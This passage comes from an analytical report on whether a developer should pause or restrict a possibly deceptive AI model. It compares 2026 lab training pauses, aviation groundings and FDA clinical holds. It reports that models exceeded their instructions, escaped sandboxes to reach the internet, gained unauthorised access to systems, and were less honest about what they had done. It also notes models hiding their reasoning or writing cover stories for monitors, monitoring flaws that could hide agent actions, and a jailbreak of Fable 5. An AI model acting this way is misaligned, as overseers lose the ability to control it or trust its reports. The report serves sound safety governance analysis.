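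OpenAI made a similar choice in August 2026. While many Astra workloads were on hold, it moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

Some of the investigators should come from outside the company. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements offer access to things like model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but argued that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

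Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice. The question about Tarn is similar, but Apollo's schedule is nearly three times as long as Northmere's. An assessor who already knew the company's systems could start much sooner than one who arrived after the probe fired.

### What a hold on internal use costs

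Companies that rely heavily on a model will find it hard to stop using it. Transformer cites Anthropic's June 2026 statement that Claude writes over 80% of its internal code. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it. Both figures come from Anthropic and measure how much Claude does, not how valuable its work is.

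A hold applies to one model, and engineers could switch to its predecessor, so Anthropic would lose only what the newer model adds, not 80% of its engineering. That loss may still be large. When OpenAI withdrew a popular internal model in 2026, an employee who posts as roon wrote that this came "at expense to internal acceleration", a remark Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*.

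Heavy use also increases the harm a misaligned model could do. If Tarn wrote twice as much of Northmere's code, a hold would cost roughly twice as much, but a dishonest Tarn would also have twice as many chances to insert a flaw. The ratio of h to c, and so the threshold, might hardly change. A company that cites its dependence on a model as a reason not to restrict it is leaving out this increase in potential harm.

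Northmere can reduce the disruption from restricting Tarn by keeping the previous model ready to take over its jobs. Monitoring also adds expense. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

### The pauses of 2026

Until 2026 there was little evidence that a leading developer would interrupt its own work over a safety concern. OpenAI and Anthropic then reported four substantial pauses in just over two months.

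| Pause | Cause | Scope | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed 20 July | A model ignored instructions and got round restrictions during internal use | Employees' access to that model | Not published | New tests, further training and monitoring of whole tasks |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capability | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; longer for its largest planned run | Safer environments and wider monitoring; for the largest run, more evidence of alignment |
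| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks; longer for some | A classifier that blocks dangerous actions; manual review of some environments |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | An agent reached the internet from a training environment meant to be offline | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | A confirmed repair and further attempts to break the system |

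The July disclosure concerned a model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case it was told to post its results only inside the company but published them on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. Before restoring limited access, the company replayed a small set of earlier cases with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. It judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. Mowshowitz approved of the pause but objected that monitoring a model that keeps trying to get round its restrictions does not fix the underlying problem.

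In August, OpenAI restricted different work in different ways. It first stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then examined each job to decide whether it could safely resume. On 18 August it was still holding back its largest planned run while it gathered more evidence about the models' behaviour from smaller runs.

In April, before its pause, Anthropic had frozen all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after repair. It later found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false positives, so flawed environments had stayed in use too long. Northmere's second team may be right that the probe is detecting a topic, but Anthropic's experience is a reason to ask for evidence before accepting that explanation.

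News reports differ on what prompted the September pause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, and the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed government websites over the summer. OpenAI's incident report, quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, dates it to 20 September and describes an agent that reached a public chatbot during training. OpenAI stopped that run first and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest, so the 11 days apply to that run and the wider pause was somewhat shorter.

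OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet, but the agent did. The company chose not to resume training that model, even though the reward system had correctly penalised what it did. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* adds that the monitoring system detected the incident after about 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours.

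OpenAI has since built a central switch called Control Room. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, each research job has its own identifier, and the model can't produce output without authorization from Control Room. Staff can stop a single job within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, frontier research jobs stop until it recovers. A company with such a switch can pause selected jobs almost as easily as all of them.

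The pause also uncovered problems nobody had been looking for, as the inspection at Davis-Besse did. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's testers found ways to reach the internet through almost every remaining service that connected its research systems to the outside. OpenAI resumed training without any internet access. It says it will keep this limit until better safeguards justify lifting it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not explain what those safeguards would be.

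Outsiders have confirmed little of this. METR and Redwood found several flaws in OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Their review ended before the September incident, so it didn't cover any repairs made after that.

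None of the four pauses followed a disputed finding of misalignment. Each company had seen a model do something it should not have done. The August pause at OpenAI rested partly on uncertain evidence, but that evidence was about Astra's capabilities, not its inclinations. Anthropic had still not determined whether its models knew they were attacking real systems, but nobody disputed that the attacks had happened. Companies may have stopped work over disputed findings without announcing it, but there is no public example.

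This limits what Northmere can learn from the pauses. They show that a developer can stop frontier training for days or weeks and recover, and that it can restrict part of its work, as *anthropic has some alignment problems* notes about both companies. But after an incident, engineers can repair a known fault and test the repair. If Northmere pauses Tarn over a probe result, there may be no fault to repair, and the pause can end only when the experiments show whether there is one.

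### Keeping models internal or ceasing to train them

By November 2026 some employees wanted to go further than temporary pauses. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, describes a debate inside OpenAI and Anthropic about unreleased models that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release. OpenAI had already shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Some people proposed keeping future frontier models only for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones entirely.

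The case for keeping models internal is that fewer people can misuse them and the developer can watch them more closely. The developer could still sell products based on the models' work in science or mathematics. Anthropic's spokesperson gave Axios the main objection: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses models itself. In 2026, unreleased models were involved in the Hugging Face break-in and in all of OpenAI's pauses, which supports this objection. Internal models also help to build and monitor their successors, so a fault in one could spread to later models even if no customer used it.

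A rule against releasing Tarn would restrict the wrong activity. Northmere's 2,000 long coding tasks a week all take place inside the company and would continue.

Halting the training of new models would remove the risks of training and prevent more capable models from reaching internal use. Supporters of this option told Axios that researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced models. Others believe the problem can be fixed, and a company that stopped alone could lose its income and its chance to study the models that worry it most. Existing models would remain in use, so Northmere would still need to decide what to do with Tarn.

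Mills's sources were anonymous, and readers can't tell from the number of people she spoke to how common their views are among thousands of employees. The sources also reported that some advanced models hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people who monitor them. If that is correct, written reasoning will become less useful for settling disputes, and companies will have to rely more on activations, the source of findings like Northmere's.

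## What to restrict in deployment: the record of aviation groundings

Northmere also has to decide what to do about Tarn Chat's customers, and it will presumably want to release Tarn itself once training ends. Aviation regulators have made decisions like these for decades, because they sometimes have to ground an aircraft type before anyone knows why one crashed.

### How a regulator grounds an aircraft type

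The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) usually grounds an aircraft type with an airworthiness directive, a binding rule about an unsafe condition in an aircraft or part. The FAA normally publishes a draft for comment first. In an emergency it can skip the draft and send the directive straight to the owners, who must obey it as soon as they receive it.

It did this in November 2025. On 4 November the left engine of a UPS cargo aircraft, an MD-11, broke away during take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, together with the pylon that attached it to the wing. All three pilots and 12 people on the ground died, according to IBTimes UK's *FedEx Cargo Jet Overruns Miami Airport Runway, Disrupting Thanksgiving Travel*. Four days later the FAA grounded every MD-11 in the US. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2025), the published version of the order, contains these elements:

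- The unsafe condition is the loss of an engine and pylon, whose cause is "currently under investigation".
- The FAA has determined that the same condition is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design.
- No aircraft may fly until its owner has inspected and repaired it by a method that a specified FAA manager has approved.
- Special flights, for example to move an aircraft to a repair base, also need that manager's approval.
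- The order is an "interim action", and the FAA may make a further rule later.

The FAA grounded these aircraft without knowing why the engine had come off or what the inspections and repairs would cost. Owners could comment until 8 January 2026, but the ban applied in the meantime.

On 14 November the FAA extended the ban to the DC-10 and MD-10, older types with similar engine pylons, which brought the total to 167 US-registered aircraft. Northmere might likewise extend a restriction on Tarn to Tarn Chat, though their similarity is weaker evidence. The FAA could compare the pylon designs, but nobody knows which parts of a model's training produced a suspected aim.

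The FAA can also prohibit flights by emergency order, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, or suspend its approval of the design, as it did with the DC-10 in 1979. Other countries' regulators decide for their own airlines and airspace. A grounding ends for each aircraft when its owner completes the required work, or for the whole type when the regulator accepts a design change.

### The 737 MAX after the first crash

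On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (House Transportation Committee, 2019). A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down. FlyerTalk's *DOT Inspector General Report Highlights 737 MAX Problems* reports that MCAS activated more than 20 times on the flight. MCAS relied on a single sensor because Boeing had not rated the risk as catastrophic in its safety analysis.

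Nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive on how pilots should respond if the nose kept pitching down. The directive did not mention MCAS. The aircraft kept flying while Boeing rewrote the software, with a target date of 12 April 2019. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the FAA had left final approval of MCAS to Boeing, and that the agency's own certification engineers examined the software in detail only after the crash.

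In early December, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. That sounds like an overwhelming case for grounding it, but the estimate covered some 4,800 aircraft over several decades, and fewer than 400 were in service. Suppose each aircraft flies for 30 years. The fleet then accumulates 144,000 aircraft-years, with one crash for every 9,600. About 350 aircraft flying until 12 April would accumulate about 125 aircraft-years, so the chance of another crash before the fix was roughly

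125 / 9,600 ≈ 1.3%

An interim decision depends on this smaller number. A regulator could perhaps defend a 1.3% risk for a few months, although a crash would probably kill more than 100 people.

However, the estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would respond correctly within 10 seconds. If one crew in ten failed, the expected number of crashes would be ten times higher and the chance of at least one before April would be about 12%. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a 2012 simulator test in which one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and called the result "catastrophic", which Boeing did not tell the FAA.

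Northmere would make a similar mistake if it kept Tarn in use and told engineers to check its code carefully, without first measuring how often they miss a planted flaw. The value of h, the harm a restriction avoids, depends heavily on that rate.

On 14 February 2019, 24 days before the second crash, Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, briefed two members of Congress on the Lion Air crash. According to the House Transportation Committee, he called it a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance.

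### The three days in March

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. China grounded its 737 MAXs the next day. The UK and the EU followed on 12 March, and Canada on the morning of 13 March. The FAA grounded the aircraft that afternoon, citing new evidence from the crash site and improved satellite data.

FAA officials later said that they had needed more detailed data to make an informed decision. Airlinerwatch (2023) reports that the Inspector General's review of emails supported this account. The preliminary flight data the agency received on 11 March were too rough to compare with those from the Lion Air crash. News reports suggested that some FAA engineers had wanted to ground the aircraft earlier and that managers overruled them.

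The regulators that acted first treated two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months as reason enough to stop flights until someone could explain them. They had no better data than the FAA, which wanted evidence of a common cause before acting.

The official reviews reached different conclusions about the FAA. The House committee's report, written by the Democratic majority's staff, found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The Inspector General found that the agency's steps after the two crashes were broadly in line with its risk-assessment process, though HSToday notes that he also identified areas for improvement. Both findings can be right, because the process allowed the aircraft to keep flying based on an estimate that depended on an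 untested assumption about pilots.

The deadly delay was the 132 days between the crashes, when the FAA had its own risk estimate and a software fix was on the way. Critics have concentrated on the three days in March, when no 737 MAX crashed. A shorter partial hold between the crashes might have been enough. For example, the FAA could have grounded the aircraft until each crew had practised an MCAS failure in a simulator, though few simulators for the type existed.

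The 737 MAX ban lasted 20 months while the FAA reviewed the flight-control system. Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors and to activate only once per event. In January 2020 it also reversed its long-standing position and recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

### Four other groundings

| Type | Evidence when the FAA acted | Delay | Scope | Length | Condition for return |
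|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1979 | Engine and pylon tore off at take-off, killing 273 people; inspectors then found damage on other aircraft | 12 days | Whole type | 37 days | Inspections and new maintenance rules |
| Boeing 787, 2013 | Two battery failures; no deaths | 9 days after the first, same day as the second | Whole type | About 3 months | Redesigned battery in a sealed, vented box |
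| 737 MAX, 2019 | Two similar crashes that killed 346 people | 135 days after the first, 3 after the second | Whole type | 20 months | New software, pilot training |
| 737-9, 2024 | A panel blew out in flight; no deaths | 1 day | 171 aircraft with that panel | About 3 weeks | Inspection and repair of each aircraft |
| MD-11, 2025 | Engine and pylon tore off at take-off, killing 15 people | 4 days | Whole type, then two related types | About 6 months | New part in each aircraft |

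The FAA acted fastest when it was obvious what had failed. On a 737-9, a version of the MAX, the panel that filled an unused exit came off at about 16,000 feet because the bolts meant to hold it were missing. The FAA had airlines inspect 40 aircraft first, used the results to write instructions for the rest, and let each aircraft return to service once it had passed inspection. It did not need to wait for a full account of how Boeing's factory had left the bolts out.

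The 787 returned to service even though investigators had not worked out why its batteries overheated. Boeing separated the battery cells better and put the battery in a steel box vented to the outside, so that a fire would do little harm whatever its cause. Northmere could similarly find a safeguard for Tarn that works whether or not the model is deceptive, such as human review of every short code change. A company with such a safeguard can lift part of a restriction before anyone settles the dispute.

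MD-11s began to return to service in May 2026. Kulisch's *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* reports that FedEx and Boeing had developed a new part to correct a flaw that led to cracks in the pylon. FedEx took the pylons off aircraft parked around the world, shipped them to Memphis and Indianapolis for the work, and gave its pilots a refresher course. Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026) reports that FedEx had most of its 29 MD-11s back in service by 30 September and plans to retire them by 2032. One overran a runway in Miami on 25 November 2026. Investigators have not established a cause or a link to the earlier fault.

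UPS retired its MD-11s instead, and a congressman from Kentucky asked the FAA to ground the type permanently. The FAA's order had banned flights until owners repaired their aircraft, so nobody had to decide in November whether the MD-11 should eventually return to service or be retired.

More than a decade before the crash, Boeing had drawn attention to the part that later cracked, according to Walsh in *FedEx Plans MD-11 Return By Late May*. *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the airline did not require the inspections that would have revealed the problem. UPS says Boeing's own guidance led it to that decision (Betz, 2026, *UPS says Boeing guidance led carrier not to adopt enhanced MD-11 inspections*). Whoever is right, Boeing's warning did not require UPS to act, and the aircraft kept flying.

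### One fault in every copy

An airline can inspect aircraft one by one because they differ. Only some 737-9s had loose bolts, so the FAA learned something about the remaining 131 from 40 inspections. But every copy of Tarn Chat has the same parameters, so testing 40 copies is no more informative than testing one copy 40 times. If one copy deceives users in a certain situation, the others probably will too.

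If each of 171 aircraft has an independent 5% chance of a fault, about nine will have it on average, and the chance that all of them do is practically zero. If there is a 5% chance that a model has a fault, either every copy has it or none does. The average number of faulty copies is the same as if the faults were independent, but the model has a 5% chance of failing everywhere at once. A developer can't reduce that risk by spreading customers across more servers.

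A disputed model is therefore more like the 737 MAX than the 737-9. All MAX aircraft had the same software, so inspecting individual aircraft could not have shown which were safe, and the fleet had to wait for a design change. For the same reason, Northmere can't return Tarn to service one copy at a time, but it can restore individual uses as each passes review. Answering questions without tools might pass weeks before unsupervised coding does, because different safeguards apply to each.

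Models are in some ways easier to fix and test than aircraft. A developer can replace every copy it runs within hours, without shipping parts, and can test one copy intensively while the others keep working. But a model may behave better when it recognises a test, a problem that inspectors of the 737 MAX did not face.

### Holding back an unreleased model

Before a model is released to the public, its developer can delay the release, limit it to chosen users or cancel it. A delay is usually the least disruptive because nobody outside the company depends on the model yet. Tarn's training ends in five weeks, and the experiments finish in six. Even if Northmere had planned to release Tarn on the day training ended, waiting for the results would delay the release by only one week, and ordinary pre-release testing would probably take up that week anyway. Northmere can therefore promise now, with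 almost no disruption to its plans, not to release Tarn while the finding is unresolved.

Limited release became common in 2026, mostly because of fears about misuse. Anthropic released Mythos 5, a version of its newest model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Vetting keeps out people who would misuse a model, but a deceptive model can mislead even trustworthy users. A limited release would reduce the risk from Tarn only if the chosen users gave it less access to their systems or checked its work more closely than the public would.

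Cancellation makes most sense when a replacement is already on the way. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. She said it was also more likely to proceed with tasks without asking the user's permission, and that it sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI said it would concentrate on the safety of future models, which it expects to be more capable.

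Jain said that a model that stays strictly within its instructions may also give up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, so its greater persistence and its tendency to exceed its instructions may be related. Northmere could face the same trade-off if it rushed to train a suspected fault out of Tarn.

Independent scientists welcomed the decision but wanted outside checks on it. Fazl Barez of Oxford, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix the underlying cause. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but added that the published information doesn't show how likely the model was to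 cause harm.

Like the training pauses, this decision did not follow a disputed finding. OpenAI saw the deception in its own tests and agreed that the model fell short. If Northmere cancelled Tarn on a 30% probability, it would probably discard a sound model, and it would have less reason to finish the experiments that could show whether its probe works. Without their results, it would face the same dispute when the probe fired on Tarn's successor.

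### Restricting a released model

Once customers depend on a model, each restriction has a different cost for them.

| Restriction | What it prevents | What it leaves | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove tools or autonomy | Actions on files, accounts and other systems | Misleading answers | Automated work stops |
| Close access to new customers | Growth in the number of people exposed | All existing use | None for existing customers |
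| Revert to an earlier model | Faults that only the newer model has | Faults that both models share | Lower quality, and products built around the newer model may break |
| Withdraw the model | Harm from any further use | Work the model has already done | Loss of the service |

Removing a model's tools is often the best first step, because it stops the actions that are hardest to undo and still lets people ask questions. Northmere can't take this step with Tarn Chat, which has no tools.

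Closing access to new customers does little to reduce exposure during a short dispute. If Tarn Chat's customer base grows by 1% a week, six weeks without new customers would reduce exposure by only about 3% on average. The measure is more useful for a product that has just launched and is growing quickly.

Reverting may be better for Tarn Chat. In the earlier calculation, withdrawing it costs $15 million a week and saves another $15 million a week on top of that if it is deceptive, so a deceptive Tarn Chat must do $30 million of harm a week. Suppose Northmere's previous chat model would keep 80% of the revenue and does not have the fault. Reverting then costs $3 million a week, and is worthwhile when

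p × $30 million > $3 million, or p > 10%

If any fault has an even chance of predating the current run, as assumed earlier, p for Tarn Chat is about 15% after the first probe result. That is well below the 50% threshold for withdrawal but high enough to justify reverting.

Northmere should first run the probe on Tarn Chat. If the probe doesn't fire, and its errors on the two models are unrelated, p falls to about 4% and Northmere can leave the product as it is. If it does fire, p rises to about 58% and Northmere should revert to the older model. Northmere should consider withdrawing both models only if the older one might have the same fault.

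Companies should also consider which users could cope with a restriction. FedEx expected the MD-11 grounding to cost it up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*, but it had almost 700 other aircraft. AVweb's *FAA Grounds the MD-11* (2025) reports that Western Global, a much smaller cargo airline that relied on the MD-11, furloughed staff. Keeping the previous model available would help both customers and the company's own engineers, if they know in advance how to switch back to it.

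### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The US government showed in June 2026 how quickly a widely used model can become unavailable. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with much stronger safeguards against use in cyberattacks. By the night of 12 June, nobody could use either version.

The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, who had found a jailbreak, or a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what followed. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies also called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company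 90 minutes to take both versions down because of a national security threat it did not explain.

The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that it came in a Commerce Department letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* reports that President Trump had approved the decision. The order relied on export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a law firm's summary, describes it as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

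CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government barred access only by foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. A restriction can end up much wider than intended if the company cannot apply it selectively.

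Anthropic contested the finding from the start. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it called the jailbreak narrow and argued that recalling models on such evidence would essentially halt all new releases in the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it.

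Later tests supported Anthropic on the narrow technical point. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that every model tested could reproduce the one attack demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government had overreacted. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, suspending Fable 5 prevented very little harm, even if the jailbreak was certainly real.

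Neither of these sources is fully independent, since Anthropic ran the tests and chose to share the report with Moussouris. A defender of the order could also reply that nobody knew on 12 June whether a small jailbreak would lead to a larger one. That might justify a short restriction, but it is hard to see why it had to cover uses unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic already had classifiers that screened cybersecurity requests. It could have broadened them for a few days and sent more of those requests to its older model, Opus 4.8.

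That is roughly how the suspension ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The government let selected US organisations, which MeriTalk describes as operating and defending critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary confirmed the government had relaxed the controls.

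The dispute was about whether people could misuse Fable 5, so the case is of little help in judging a finding of misalignment. But it is the closest public example of a released model being restricted while the evidence was in dispute. Unlike the MD-11 order, the letter to Anthropic did not describe the hazard. The FAA also told owners from the first day that they could fly again after an approved inspection and repair.

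### Published parameters

Northmere can switch off Tarn Chat because the model runs on the company's own servers and customers only exchange text with it. If Northmere had published the model's parameters, or weights, anyone could copy them, run the model on their own computers and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Those copies would keep working even if Northmere deleted the original.

A legal order would not solve the problem. The FAA could send its emergency directive to all known owners because aircraft are registered, but no one keeps a register of who has downloaded a model. A regulator could order large hosting companies to stop offering it, and many businesses would probably comply, but private copies would remain. The EU's power to require a model's recall has the same limit.

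Developers should therefore delay publication on much weaker evidence than they would need to suspend a hosted product. Suppose the weekly harm from a misaligned model equals the weekly cost of delaying a sound one. For a hosted product the threshold is 50%, since a restriction avoids harm only while it lasts. But if people would go on using published copies for three years, or 156 weeks, a six-week delay that ends with the right answer costs six weeks of benefit if the model is sound and avoids 156 weeks of harm if it is not. The threshold is then

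6 / (6 + 156) ≈ 3.7%

This calculation leaves out a benefit of publication. Outside researchers could run their own probes on the model, which might settle the dispute sooner. Northmere can get much of that benefit by giving a few independent groups access to the parameters on secure computers, and it can revoke that access later.

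## Writing, answering and lifting a hold: the FDA procedure

When the US government suspended Fable 5, it did not describe the hazard in its letter to Anthropic. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, must give a company written reasons when it stops a drug trial. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA must reply by a fixed date. Northmere's panel could borrow much of this procedure when it puts the restrictions on Tarn into writing.

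### How the FDA imposes a hold

A company that wants to test a new drug on people (the sponsor) first files an investigational new drug application. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. A clinical hold is an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one under way. During a hold, no new patients may receive the drug, and patients already taking it should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

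The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) sets out the grounds. The FDA can stop a Phase 1 trial, usually the first in people, if:

- participants face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury"
- the investigators lack the necessary training and experience
- the brochure that describes the drug to investigators is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete
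- the application does not contain enough information to assess the risks
- the trial concerns a life-threatening disease and excludes men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring

It can stop a later trial for any of these reasons, or because the design is clearly too poor to meet the trial's objectives.

Missing information is the most useful ground for a hold when a finding is disputed, because the FDA can act on it without showing that the drug is dangerous. FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision*, an archived handbook page, says the agency uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a trial avoids unreasonable risk. Sometimes a single case is enough for the FDA to act. BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'* reports that in January 2026 the FDA stopped work on two of Regenxbio's gene therapies after one participant, who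 had received only one of them, developed a brain tumour.

Under a rule like this, Northmere's second team could not defeat a hold by pointing out that nobody has proved Tarn deceptive. But "cannot confirm", taken literally, would stop every frontier model, as would too strict a rule on safety cases. The FDA avoids the equivalent problem by specifying what an application must contain, and Northmere would likewise have to specify which questions about Tarn need answers.

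The FDA must try to resolve the problem with the sponsor before it orders a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious danger. In 2000 guidance, the agency said that these discussions resolve most potential holds, particularly those about how doctors will monitor patients. The drug centre's manual, FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), requires a manager to join the discussion and staff to keep a record of it. FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2023) lets the centre for biological products, which handles gene therapies, skip the discussion if the sponsor has already stopped the trial for safety reasons and is investigating.

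If the discussion fails, the director of the division reviewing the drug decides. The director can give the order by telephone, but must say which trials it covers and briefly explain why. A written explanation must follow within 30 days. In its letter, the drug centre also tells the sponsor what to do about each problem, and lists any comments unrelated to the hold separately.

When the FDA drew up these rules in 1987, one commenter asked for 48 hours' notice of any hold imposed for safety reasons. Another asked that holds unrelated to participants' safety or rights not take effect until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals. The FDA refused both requests. It argued that its reviewers have little time to decide and that the right amount of notice depends on how immediate the danger is.

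### The sponsor's answer

To have a hold lifted, the sponsor sends a complete response, which addresses every deficiency in the FDA's letter. The FDA then has 30 days to answer in writing. An incomplete response does not start the 30-day period. If the letter lists four problems, and the sponsor answers three on day 40 and the last on day 70, the FDA's answer is due on day 100.

The drug centre must tell a sponsor within 14 days if its response is incomplete, because the sponsor could otherwise lose weeks before finding out. The centre introduced this limit when it revised its manual, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises* (2018). The biological products centre allows itself 30 days.

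The drug centre's manual distinguishes between addressing a deficiency and resolving it. A response can be complete even if the FDA later rejects it, so a sponsor can presumably argue that a supposed problem does not exist and still get an answer within 30 days. Northmere's second team would want to make that kind of argument.

The FDA can then lift the hold, replace it with a partial hold or continue it. It may continue the hold because of a new problem it noticed in the response. If it misses the 30-day deadline, it telephones the sponsor to explain the delay, but the trial stays stopped. A new trial, by contrast, can begin if the FDA says nothing for 30 days.

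A sponsor that disagrees with the reasons for a hold can ask the FDA to reconsider. An ombudsman handles procedural complaints, such as late replies. For a scientific dispute, the sponsor talks first to the reviewers and then to their supervisors. It may bring its own experts and suggest that the FDA invite others. The FDA can also refer a major question to one of its standing advisory committees, but the sponsor has no right to a referral. The agency previously tried a more formal appeals process and abandoned it, partly because companies rarely used it successfully. In the present system, the FDA decides appeals against its own holds.

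If every trial under an application stays on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive. It must first let the sponsor object, and a continuing dispute about the hold can be a good reason to keep the application active.

### How often holds happen and how long they last

In the 2013 fiscal year, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 first-time applications and put 125 of them, or 8.9%, on hold within 30 days. Within a year it had lifted 64 of the holds, after a median of 111 days (range 32 to 341). The median leaves out the 61 applications that stayed on hold or were withdrawn by their sponsors, so a company facing a hold can expect to wait longer than 111 days.

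Few of these holds followed harm to a patient. The trial plan was a reason in 67 cases, and in 62 of those the problem was a gap in the plan, such as weak rules for detecting side effects or for taking a patient off the drug. Product quality was a reason in 60 cases, including 22 in which the sponsor had not supplied proper certificates of analysis, the laboratory documents that show what a batch contains. Animal toxicology was a reason in 39 cases. Many applications had more than one problem.

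Holds have become more common since then. Awesome Capital (2024), a blog, summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis of FDA records. Between 2017 and 2021 the newspaper counted 664 holds in an average year, and in 2022 it counted 747. Holds rose by 66% between 2014 and 2021 while applications rose by 43%, so holds per application rose by about 16%. The blog also cites an FDA analysis of 956 cancer treatments from 2014 to 2017. Of these, 75 went on hold, two-thirds of them before a Phase 1 trial had begun.

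Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development*, studied 39 holds on cancer drugs that companies disclosed between 2016 and 2021. The median hold lasted 74 days for toxicity and 108 days for manufacturing problems. After a toxicity hold, the median loss in market value was 15% for small and medium-sized companies and zero for large ones. These holds may not be typical, because only publicly traded companies have to disclose holds (CGTLive, 2024).

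Northmere's six weeks would be short by these standards. Drug companies usually answer questions that regulators have asked many times before, and it still takes them months, so Northmere should plan for its experiments to run late.

### The dispute over Elevidys

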